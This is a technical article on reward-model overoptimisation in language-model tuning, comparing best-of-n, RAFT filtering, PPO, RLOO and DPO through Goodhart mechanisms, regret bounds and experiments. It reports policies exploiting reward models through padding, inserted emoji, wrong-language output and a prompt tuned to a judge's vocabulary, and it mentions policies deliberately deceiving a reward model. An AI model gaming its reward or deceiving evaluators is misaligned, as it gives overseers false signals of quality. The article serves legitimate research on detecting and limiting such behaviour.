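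Answer length is a plausible example for language models. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model could learn that longer is always better. That rule would work until optimisation produced answers longer than any in the training data, because at that point the extra length might only be padding.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Regressional error occurs within the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated, so developers can estimate and correct for it. Extremal error is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside that range.

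Rare answers are a problem even when the training data includes a few of them. In the worked example, a set of 2,000 comparisons between random answers would contain about four exploits. Mistakes on four pairs would barely affect the reward model's training loss or its accuracy on test pairs. Yet best-of-1,000 makes exploits 632 times as common as in the starting model's answers.

Gao and colleagues interpreted their scaling laws in these terms. They linked regressional error to the constant α, which sets the early gain. They expected extremal error to account for most of β, and therefore for the fall in true quality. This reading is reasonable, but their experiments did not separate the two mechanisms.

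Gui and colleagues tested this more directly by changing a reward model's input while keeping the answers fixed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When reward models received both the question and the answer, best-of-n showed no statistically clear fall in accuracy. When one of them, Tulu, received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256.

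The unfamiliar format was probably to blame for the drop, rather than the missing question. Tulu lacked the question in both cases, but when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and masked only the question, the drop was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. This is what extremal Goodhart predicts, though the evidence comes from one reward model on one set of problems.

Moving away from the starting model does not by itself lower true quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a counterexample with three equally likely answers, one of which the reward model overrates by 1 point. Shifting towards a different answer can take the policy 0.28 nats from the starting model and reduce the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, whereas shifting towards the overrated answer can raise the error to 0.40 within only 0.013 nats.

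A reward model error can also do harm even when the bad answer is common. In another of Wahi's examples, the reward model gives its highest score to a worthless answer that the starting model produces half the time. Taking the higher-scoring of just two samples cuts the expected true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

The other two mechanisms play a smaller part in the experiments so far. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with its own goals, to manipulate the measure. For language models, this would mean a policy that deliberately deceives the reward model.

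### A limit on the damage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a general bound on how much harm a given amount of reward error can do in best-of-n. The bound follows from the fact that best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model.

Best-of-n can return an answer y only if at least one of the n samples is y. If each sample is y with probability π₀(y|x), the chance of this is at most n × π₀(y|x), because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. In the example, exploits make up 0.1% of samples, so best-of-100 can return one at most 10% of the time. The actual figure is 9.5%.

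The next step turns this cap into a limit on the reward error. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers:

ε² = the average, over answers y drawn from π₀, of (proxy reward − true reward)².

Since no answer becomes more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on the selected answers is at most nε². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of an error is never more than the square root of the mean squared error. Therefore

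average error on the selected answers ≤ √(n × ε²).

In the example, ε² = 0.001 × 1.2² = 0.00144. At n = 21, the bound is 0.17 and the actual average error is 0.02. At n = 100, the bound is 0.38 and the error is 0.11. At n = 1,000, the bound is 1.20 and the error is 0.76. Repeated filtering can exceed the n-fold cap because its rounds compound.

The bound alone would suggest keeping n as small as possible. But a small sample may contain no good answer at all, so the best n also depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the starting model gives to the answers a good policy would produce. Huang and colleagues measure it by comparing the starting model with some better policy π*:

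C = the average, over answers y drawn from π*, of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x).

A high C means poor coverage. If π* gives only the good answers in the example, keeping their relative proportions from the starting model, each becomes five times as likely, so C = 5. If only one answer in a thousand were good, C would be 1,000.

The two considerations together limit the regret, which is how far the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π*. Once n is large enough compared with C, and up to a constant factor,

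regret ≤ R_max × C × log(R_max/ε) / n + √(n × ε²),

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that the samples contain nothing as good as π* would produce, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the reward error, which grows with n.

Coverage can determine whether optimisation helps at all. Suppose good answers in the example were as rare as exploits, at 0.1% each, and the rest were ordinary. The reward model would make the same errors, but the expected true reward would start at 0.50, never rise above that, and fall to 0.30 at n = 1,000. Each extra sample would be as likely to add an exploit as a good answer, and the exploit would be selected whenever both appeared.

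If we ignore small logarithmic factors, the n that balances the two terms is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the guaranteed regret is proportional to (C × ε²)^(1/3). Making the typical error ε eight times smaller therefore raises the best n about fourfold and cuts the guaranteed regret to about a quarter. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n can't guarantee a better rate in general. They also showed that a more cautious selection rule, called inference-time pessimism, cuts the guaranteed regret eightfold for the same reduction in error.

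This is a worst-case result. For any n and any sufficiently small ε, some combination of starting model, reward model and true reward makes best-of-n lose about √(n × ε²), apart from logarithmic factors. The proof may use a different combination for each n, so it does not show that a single reward model gets steadily worse at this rate.

The bound is also loose because ε² measures the size of errors and not whether they change the ranking. In the example, adding 5 to every score would raise ε² from almost nothing to about 25, but best-of-n would select the same answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure.

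### When errors cause no fall

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so its results depend on how true reward changes along that order. To see this, we can rank the starting model's answers from lowest to highest proxy reward and plot the average true reward at each rank. In the worked example, this curve is 0.5 for the first 79.9% of answers, 1 for the next 20%, and 0 for the top 0.1%. As n grows, best-of-n picks answers from a narrower band at the top of the ranking, roughly the highest 1/n.

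The four patterns in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* depend on the slopes at the two ends of this curve. The slope at the bottom determines whether selection helps or harms at first, and the slope at the top determines which it does in the end.

Reordering the same three kinds of answer can produce all four patterns. The third row below also needs different shares.

| Order by proxy reward, lowest to highest | True reward at n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
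|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 79.9%, exploit 0.1%, good 20% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary 79.9%, good 20%, exploit 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary 60%, exploit 39.9%, good 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Good 20%, ordinary 79.9%, exploit 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The only difference between the first row and the original example is that the reward model gives exploits 0.9 instead of 1.2. This is still far above their true reward of 0, but good answers now score higher than exploits. A good answer therefore gets the top score whenever the sample contains one, and the true reward never falls.

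*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also overstates a theorem by claiming that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is bounded. The theorem matters in practice because HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing n, relies on there being a single peak. If one answer in a million in the original example had a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1.5, the expected true reward would have two turning points: it would rise to 0.97, fall to about 0.01 at n = 10,000, and climb back above 0.99 by n = 10 million.

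Gui and colleagues proved a more careful version, in which the best-of-n curve can have fewer turning points than the curve of average true reward against rank, but not more. If average true reward never decreases with rank, best-of-n never lowers it, however large the reward model's errors are.

Tests on real answers suggest that true quality often does not fall at modest n. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Quality fell in only a few combinations, all of them in programming.

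Results can differ even on the same task. Gui and colleagues found no clear fall in accuracy up to n = 256 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues used a different reward model and several starting models, and found that accuracy rose and then declined.

A curve that is still rising at the largest n tested may fall at larger n, and no set of answers can rule this out for values of n larger than the set. An exploit that occurs in one in a thousand answers appears in only 3% of sets of 32 answers and 23% of sets of 256.

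## The view that filtering fails as reinforcement learning does

A rare exploit may never appear in a single selection, but filtering methods repeat the selection over many rounds. One side of the dispute holds that this makes filtering fail in the same way as reinforcement learning. On this view, the flaw is in the reward model, so any method that raises the proxy reward far enough will exploit it, and the choice of method affects only how soon that happens.

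### RAFT and PPO on the same reward models

The most direct test is in an appendix to the RAFT paper. Dong and colleagues used the reward model from their main experiments, built from the language model Open-LLaMA-3B, as the gold model. They trained two weaker reward models as proxies, one from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and one from GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They then ran RAFT (with K = 16) and PPO against each proxy and recorded the gold reward during training.

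Gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT reached much higher peaks than PPO in both proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward then dropped significantly. With the GPT-Neo proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later fall was much smaller. Dong and colleagues attributed the smaller fall to closer agreement between this proxy and the gold model. Under both methods, gold reward tended to drop once the proxy reward's growth had slowed or stopped, and they recommended stopping early.

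The result fits the view well, since a better reward model made the fall shallower and a change of method did not remove it. But the test was small, with one starting model and one set of prompts, and Dong and colleagues called it "an initial study". They also rescaled all the rewards by the lowest and highest values across the runs, so the curves show the shape of the decline, but its size can't be compared with other experiments. They did not compare the two methods at equal KL divergence.

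The deeper fall under RAFT is also hard to interpret. In the paper's experiments, PPO trained only a small set of added weights, because full training did not fit in memory, and it normally used a KL penalty. RAFT updated the whole model and by default used no KL penalty, so it may simply have optimised the weak proxy harder.

The gold model is another limitation. Gao and colleagues labelled their proxies' training data with the gold model, so every disagreement was an error by the proxy. Dong and colleagues describe no such relabelling, and their three reward models probably all learned from the same human comparisons. If so, the gold curve would not show any mistake the models shared.

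### The same end point by different routes

There is also a theoretical reason to expect both methods to fail. Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible answers. As n grows, the probability that best-of-n returns one of the highest-scoring answers approaches 1. The same happens with the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective as the penalty coefficient β shrinks towards zero. If several answers tie for the highest score, both methods keep the proportions those answers had under the starting model. Both methods therefore approach the same limit, which is the starting model restricted to its highest-scoring answers. If those answers are worse than the ones the policy produced earlier, true reward must fall at some point as n grows or β shrinks.

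Dong and colleagues give RAFT the same target. They define the ideal solution as a policy that gives probability 1 to the answer with the highest proxy reward, and they repeat the selection because each round brings the policy closer to this ideal.

The speed of that approach follows from ranks. As before, let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer, and assume no ties. A random answer from the starting model ranks below u with probability u. The best of K answers ranks below u only if all K do, which has probability

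uᴷ.

Now suppose that fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly. In the second round, each of the K new answers ranks below u with probability uᴷ, so the best of them does so with probability

(uᴷ)ᴷ = u^(K²).

After T rounds the probability is u^(Kᵀ), which is exactly the distribution of best-of-n with n = Kᵀ. The KL divergence from the starting model is then

KL = T log K − 1 + 1/Kᵀ,

so every round after the first adds roughly another log K nats, or 2.8 nats for K = 16. The cap on how much more likely an answer can become also rises, from K-fold to Kᵀ-fold.

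The table compares perfect RAFT rounds with K = 10 to the exact KL-penalised optimum in the three-answer example, where 0.1% of answers were exploits and the average true reward started at 0.60. The KL values are lower than the formula gives because answers of the same kind tie.

| Method | KL (nats) | Exploits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, round 1 (n = 10) | 1.12 | 1.0% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
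| RAFT, round 2 (n = 100) | 1.80 | 9.5% | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| RAFT, round 3 (n = 1,000) | 4.30 | 63.2% | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| RAFT, round 4 (n = 10,000) | 6.91 | 100.0% | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 1.49 | 3.5% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 2.22 | 21.4% | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 6.81 | 99.1% | 1.20 | 0.01 |

After four rounds of RAFT, far fewer than the usual 10 to 12, almost every answer is an exploit that the starting model wrote once in a thousand attempts. Reducing β in reinforcement learning does the same damage, and the two methods give nearly the same results on these answers. At β = 0.064, the penalised optimum is 1.81 nats from the starting model and has a true reward of 0.90, which matches RAFT's second round.

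RAFT also moves in large steps, and a larger K makes them larger. In this example, true reward under best-of-n peaks at n = 21, but perfect rounds go from n = 10 to n = 100, so a developer who checked quality after every round would have to stop after the first.

How closely the methods match depends on how much the reward model overrates the exploit. If it gave exploits a score of 5 instead of 1.2, the order of the answers and RAFT's true reward in each round would stay the same. The penalised optimum, however, depends on the size of the exploit's lead, and its true reward would not exceed 0.62 at any β. Filtering could then do far better than the penalised objective if it stopped in time, though its true reward would still reach zero after four rounds.

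### When fine-tuning copies imperfectly

No real model reproduces the selected answers exactly. To see what difference this makes, suppose that fine-tuning goes only halfway, so that the new policy is an equal mixture of the old policy and its best-of-10 distribution. In the three-answer example, true reward after each of the first five rounds would be 0.77, 0.86, 0.80, 0.51 and 0.25. The peak comes later and is lower than with perfect copying, but the decline still comes. In general, if the new policy takes a share a from the selected distribution, each round multiplies the share of a rare exploit by about

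1 − a + aK,

which is 5.5 for a = 0.5 and K = 10, compared with 10 for perfect copying.

Chance also matters, because RAFT trains on only one answer per prompt. With 2,048 prompts and K = 10, the first round would select about 20 exploits of the kind in the example, so they are very unlikely to disappear by chance. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would appear in only 2% of such rounds. When it does not appear, training on other answers probably makes it even rarer, and it may vanish before the policy can learn it. Finite sampling therefore gives filtering some protection against the rarest exploits. PPO has this protection too, because it also learns only from answers that the policy has sampled.

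Fine-tuning can also spread an exploit faster than the formula predicts. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so one that has learned an exploit from 20 prompts may apply it to thousands of others. The Kᵀ-fold cap holds for exact copying, but a real training run may exceed it.

Some filtering methods mix the selected answers with human-written ones. Suppose selected answers make up a share λ of the training data, the human-written answers contain no exploits, and the model copies this mixture exactly. An exploit found in a small share e of the model's answers will then appear in a share of about λKe after the next round. It dies out if λ is below 1/K and spreads otherwise. With K = 10 and a half-and-half mixture, the exploit becomes about five times as common in each early round, and the human data eventually limits it to roughly half of all answers.

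Researchers have studied such loops in generative models of all kinds, and call them self-consuming training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) studies models that repeatedly train on selected samples of their own output. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), its main conclusion is that selection implicitly optimises a fixed preference signal. The later paper lists amplified bias as the risk and real data as a stabiliser. When a reward model selects the samples, the signal includes its errors, so the loop optimises those too.

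*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) illustrates the tendency with an image model trained repeatedly on selected samples in the style of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class that the selection preferred most. Aeroplanes are acceptable pictures, so this shows narrowing rather than a loss of quality. In a second experiment, an attacker manipulated the selection, and adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect. An attacker's choices differ from a reward model's mistakes, but both put unwanted samples into the next round's training data.

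### Decline without a separate reward model

If the method hardly matters, a decline should also appear where developers use neither PPO nor filtering. Direct alignment methods such as DPO offer such a case. DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt.

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves

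loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ).

The policy can thus learn straight from the labelled pairs, and it writes no answers during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply other loss functions to the same difference. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO.

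With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, so repeated training on the same pairs can't be the cause of the decline. These models tended to exploit length, but penalising long answers did not stop the decline.

The 2022 reinforcement learning law fits these win rates well, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, fits about equally well. The best-of-n law has that quadratic form. The win rates rise and then fall, but the data are not enough to tell which of the two laws describes this pattern.

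It is less clear whether the cause is the same. PPO and RAFT repeatedly use a reward model to score new answers, some unlike its training data, while DPO does not. Rafailov and colleagues trace DPO's problem to its loss function, which very different policies can minimise. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory labels, one that prefers the first answer to the second and one that prefers the second to the first. If the starting model gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the tuned policy does too. A policy that gives each of them half the probability meets this condition, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to the third answer, which no annotator saw, and splits the rest equally between the first two.

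Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so they leave many such gaps. In a small artificial task with one labelled pair of sequences, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This supports a broad version of the view, that optimising hard against limited preference data goes wrong under many methods. It is weaker evidence about RAFT, which uses a separate reward model and does not train directly against rejected answers.

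A score can be exploited even when the policy's weights do not change. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic process revised a prompt to earn better marks from a judge model. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. Quality did not fall, but the gain was false, and it came from a weakness in the score that a trained policy could also have exploited.

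### Repeated filtering in machine translation

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test of RAFT than the 2023 appendix. Its reward models were quality estimation models, which use only the source sentence and its translation to predict how people would rate the translation. The paper covered twelve settings, combining three reward models, two translation models and two groups of languages. Each round of RAFT used 1,024 sentences and K = 8. In place of a gold reward model, the paper used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one.

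With the first reward model, COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT fell during training in three of four settings while the reward rose. In two of these, BLEURT rose before it fell, and in the third it fell from the start. The same happened in most settings with the other two reward models. The harm was smaller where training had a good stopping point. When He and colleagues chose a checkpoint by its performance on separate development data, BLEURT ended above the starting model's score in eight of the twelve settings and below it in four.

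The reward model made obvious errors. It gave 2.84 to a correct English translation of a Chinese phrase about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky, but 5.60 to the same translation followed by an invented list of five drinking tips, and 4.58 to a German translation, which was in the wrong language. Such errors were uncommon in the early and middle rounds and then surged, much as the exploits do in the three-answer example.

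He and colleagues then corrected the reward without changing the training method. They excluded any translation that was in the wrong language or unusually long or short for its source. One of the worst cases had been NLLB-200, a model for translating between 200 languages, on pairs involving Ukrainian. RAFT had lowered its average BLEURT score from 59.4 to 41.4. Training with the corrected reward instead raised it from 59.4 to 65.9. This is the strongest evidence that the fault lay in the reward, since only the reward had changed. In one setting, however, NLLB-200 ended slightly below its starting score with or without the correction, which He and colleagues attribute to errors that their two checks do not catch.

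They also tried minimum risk training, which adjusts the probabilities of all sampled translations according to their scores instead of copying the best one. This also raised the reward while BLEURT fell. The comparison is weak because they tested it in only one setting and had trouble training it stably.

The starting model mattered as well as the reward model. RAFT raised the average BLEURT score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 11 points, with the same reward model and languages as in the training that ruined NLLB-200. The reward model could overrate German text in both cases, but this does harm only if the policy writes German. NLLB-200 may have written in the wrong language more often because it had learned many languages, though He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

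No human raters confirmed the decline, and automatic metrics can fail in the same way as reward models. A second metric, COMET, rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT collapsed. When He and colleagues read the translations, they found many in the wrong language, so the fall in BLEURT reflected a real decline in this case. COMET resembles the reward model, which probably explains why its score rose despite the problem.

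Human ratings are available for a related method, ReST, described in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023). In a Grow step, the policy writes many translations of each source sentence. In an Improve step, it trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps with rising thresholds follow each Grow step, so ReST reuses its samples more than RAFT does.

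On German-to-English translation, the average reward was 70.9 for the starting model, 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and 83.1 after a second Grow step with three more Improve steps. Raters then scored translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST they judged beat the starting model, but the ranking by human scores differed from the ranking by reward. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that one Grow step was best for human readers, although the reward kept rising with more. They suspected that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the original.

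This overoptimisation was mild. People liked the translations less after further rounds of filtering, but they still preferred them to the starting model's. The reward varied much more among translations that people scored 3 or lower than among better ones, perhaps because the reward model was trained mostly on good translations. This may help explain the decline, since Gui and colleagues proved that errors with this pattern, if they are normally distributed, eventually make best-of-n favour bad answers. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its reward.

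One result in the same paper counts against the view that only the reward model matters. PPO, with about as much training data as ReST used in one Grow step, raised the average reward by less than a point, to 71.6. But its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. If the method affected only the speed of the decline, PPO should have lost little quality for so small a gain in reward. The difference may be because ReST kept the original human translations in its training data, but the experiment did not separate this from the change of algorithm.

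## The view that filtering is safer, and the reply from reinforcement learning

In the translation experiments, ReST preserved quality better than PPO did. Supporters of filtering take such results as a sign that the choice of method matters. They accept that a flawed reward model can harm the results of any method, but argue that filtering is less vulnerable. Dong and colleagues note that RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so errors in their size should do less harm, and that developers can read the selected answers before training on them. They also found that RAFT raised the reward while disturbing the language model less than PPO did.

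Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) give the fullest reply in *Back to Basics*. They agree that PPO is a poor choice for tuning language models but replace it with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm rather than with filtering.

### Ranks and noisy scores

PPO's updates depend on the size of the reward model's scores, but that size often isn't meaningful. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained, for example, was overconfident. When it predicted a clear winner between two answers, annotators agreed with it less often than its scores implied.

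To test whether ranking protects against bad scores, Dong and colleagues ran RAFT (with K = 32) and PPO while adding random noise to the scores in three ways:

- noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every score;
- the same noise on all answers to a random fifth of the prompts, plus a bias of between −0.75 and 1 that was the same for every answer to a prompt;
- the same noise on a random fifth of individual answers, each with its own bias.

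Dong and colleagues then tracked the reward without the noise. PPO trained with noise learned much more slowly and ended with a lower reward, and biased noise led it to a different final model. RAFT stayed close to its noise-free run. They explain that noise sometimes puts a second-best answer into RAFT's training set, but the set as a whole is still much better than the policy's average answer.

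PPO was at a disadvantage in this test for two reasons. It sampled only one answer per prompt, so it could not cancel a bias shared by all answers to that prompt. Dong and colleagues also did not shift the rewards so that the starting model scored about zero, a step they normally used to stabilise PPO.

Ahmadian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different opponent. Their preferred algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples k answers to each prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

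advantage of answer i = R(yᵢ) − average R of the other k − 1 answers.

It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. If two answers score 3 and 1, their advantages are +2 and −2. If they score 3 and 2.9, their advantages are only +0.1 and −0.1. RAFT would give the first answer the same weight in both cases and ignore the second.

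Ahmadian and colleagues added noise with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 to the reward scores. The noise-free reward fell under both methods, but at 3 and 5 it fell far more under RAFT. They attribute the larger drop to RAFT training only on the top-ranked answer, which makes errors in the ranking more damaging.

A small calculation supports the reply from reinforcement learning. Suppose the true scores of two answers differ by 1 point. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1, the worse answer ranks first 24% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5, this rises to 44%, and RAFT chooses almost at random. RLOO's updates also vary more, but their average does not change, because noise with a mean of zero averages out in the difference between two scores.

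The number of answers and the size of the noise explain much of the conflict between the two tests. Dong and colleagues found that the best of K answers from the starting model scored 2.48 on average with K = 8 and 3.43 with K = 32. If scores are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 among answers to the same prompt. The table uses that figure to estimate how much true reward a single selection gains.

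| Noise (standard deviation) | Share of the gain that remains | Gain with K = 2 | Gain with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.85 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.70 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 45% | 0.38 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.24 | 0.89 |

A given level of noise removes the same share of the gain at any K (the number of answers per prompt), but more gain remains when K is large. Selecting among 32 answers with noise of 5 gains about as much as selecting between two answers with no noise. Ahmadian and colleagues used only two or four answers per prompt, and the gap they stress appears at noise levels that Dong and colleagues did not test. At noise of 1, which both tests included, RAFT should lose little, and its loss was small in Dong and colleagues' test.

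The rest of the conflict arises because the two results compare filtering with different reinforcement learning methods. RAFT, a filtering method, was more robust than PPO but less robust than RLOO, so the results are compatible. Some reinforcement learning methods also ignore shifts in the scores, as filtering does. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect on RLOO or GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it is unaffected if they are all doubled.

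A deeper reply is that filtering is itself a form of reinforcement learning with a modified reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) proves this for a broad family of filtering methods: the distribution of the selected samples is the exact solution of a KL-penalised objective, but with a reshaped reward. Best-of-n gives a simple case. If u is the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by

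n × uⁿ⁻¹ = n × exp( (n − 1) log u ).

This has the same form as the KL-penalised solution, π₀ × exp(r/β), with log u in place of the reward and β = 1/(n − 1).

The reshaped reward can't exceed zero, however high the raw score, so ranking protects against an exploit with a hugely inflated score. But this protection depends on mild selection. At n = 32, best-of-n boosts the top answer only 1.4 times as much as an answer at the 99th percentile, while at n = 1,000 the ratio is about 23,000.

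Neither noise test shows how the methods handle exploits. A policy can learn to produce exploits because they recur, but both tests added fresh random noise unrelated to an answer's content, so no type of answer could consistently benefit from it.

### Reading the selected answers

RAFT finishes generating and selecting answers before it trains on them, so developers can examine the training set and remove anything suspicious. Dong and colleagues needed to do this in an early version of their experiment. Their reward model wrongly favoured answers that contained emoji or the "#" sign, and the policy soon began inserting both at random places. They noticed because the diversity of the selected answers dropped quickly. They then cleaned or deleted the affected answers without retraining the reward model.

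The incident supports both sides. Filtering let the developers catch and correct the problem, but it also exploited the reward model quickly, and the policy's behaviour had changed before the diversity measures revealed the problem.

Inspection works well for exploits that a reader would recognise, because the amplification that makes repeated filtering dangerous also makes these exploits easier to spot. Suppose an obvious exploit makes up one in 10,000 of the policy's answers and always gets the top score. With K = 32 and 2,048 prompts, about seven of the 2,048 selected answers would contain it, and someone who read 50 selected answers at random would have an 85% chance of missing it. If the policy copied the selected answers exactly, the exploit would appear in nearly 10% of the answers selected in the next round, and the chance of missing it in another 50 would be under 1%.

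Reading the selected answers helps much less when each one looks reasonable by itself. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a scorer that gives wordy answers slightly higher scores, so that repeated fine-tuning on the top outputs could make every answer too long. RAFT's answers in the main experiment averaged 156 tokens, compared with 145 for the starting model. Dong and colleagues interpret the extra length as more detail, which is plausible because the answers that annotators preferred in the original data averaged 154. But a reader who saw only individual answers could not easily tell when extra detail had become padding.

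Confident factual mistakes are harder still to catch, because a reviewer may miss the same errors as the reward model. Diversity measures would not help either if the mistakes were varied and fluent. Automatic checks also have limits. In the translation experiments of He and colleagues, they caught outputs in the wrong language or of odd length, but one setting still ended below its starting score.

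Developers can also inspect answers during reinforcement learning by saving those that PPO or RLOO samples, reading the ones with the highest scores, and adding a penalty for any exploit they find. Filtering makes this easier in practice because there is a natural pause before each round of training, when developers can delete bad examples.

### How far each method disturbs the model

The third argument rests on RAFT's main results. Dong and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Besides the proxy reward, they measured the model's perplexity on held-out answers that annotators had preferred. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so a rise suggests that tuning has damaged what the model had learned about good ordinary answers.

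| Model | Proxy reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 |

RAFT with K = 32 reached a higher reward than either PPO model, with lower perplexity. Seven human judges compared answers to 100 prompts. Against PPO with the stronger KL penalty, they preferred RAFT on 66 prompts and PPO on 14, with 20 ties. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, they preferred RAFT on 44 and PPO on 32, with 24 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 favoured RAFT in both comparisons, by 65 to 32 and 69 to 28.

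These results show that RAFT worked well, but they are weak evidence that filtering changes a model less than reinforcement learning does. As in their overoptimisation test, Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (low-rank adapters) under PPO and did not match KL divergence between the two methods. They also acknowledge that RAFT changes the model considerably in its early rounds. RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better than PPO only above a reward of about 1.85, so PPO may be preferable when developers want a slight change.

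Perplexity is also a poor detector of exploits, because it shows whether a model can still predict good answers but not how often it writes bad ones. Suppose a policy writes an exploit half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting model. This halves the probability of every ordinary answer, which lowers its log-probability by log 2, or 0.69 nats. Over a 150-token answer, that would raise the perplexity only from 3.78 to about 3.80.

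Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts and answering in dialogue, using two language models, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-7B. All methods used the same reward model within each setting. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, and the table gives the percentage of answers it preferred to the reference.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, LLaMA |
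|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RAFT beat PPO in every setting, which agrees with Dong and colleagues. But RLOO beat RAFT at the same k every time, so PPO's weakness is little evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The PPO runs may also have gone wrong. In the LLaMA dialogue setting, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and RAFT with k = 4.

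Ahmadian and colleagues tested the claim about disturbance by varying the KL penalty with k = 2. At a coefficient of 0.1, RLOO and RAFT ended at the same KL divergence from the starting model, but RLOO had the higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, where the stronger penalty should have kept the model closer to its starting point, RAFT had a lower reward and a larger divergence than RLOO.

The likely reason is that the two methods use the penalised score differently. At the exact optimum, log(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant, so the penalised score r − β log(π/π₀) is the same for every answer to a prompt. RLOO's advantages are then zero, and the policy stops changing. RAFT still selects one answer and trains on it as strongly as before. These updates cancel out on average, but with few samples they can move the policy at random. A stronger penalty puts the optimum closer to the starting model,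 so RAFT sooner reaches the point where its selection is random.

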